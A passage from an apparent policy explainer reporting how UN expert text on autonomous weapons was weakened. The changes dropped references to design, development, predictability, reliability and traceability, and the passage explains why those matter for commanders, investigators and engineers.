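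The version the experts adopted in September keeps the principle that the law requires human judgement and control. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. It no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, or whether they should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Commanders need predictable and reliable weapons to know what they are launching, and investigators need to be able to trace what a weapon did. The references to design and development covered the engineers, who may be the only people able to know that the software confuses buses with troop carriers.
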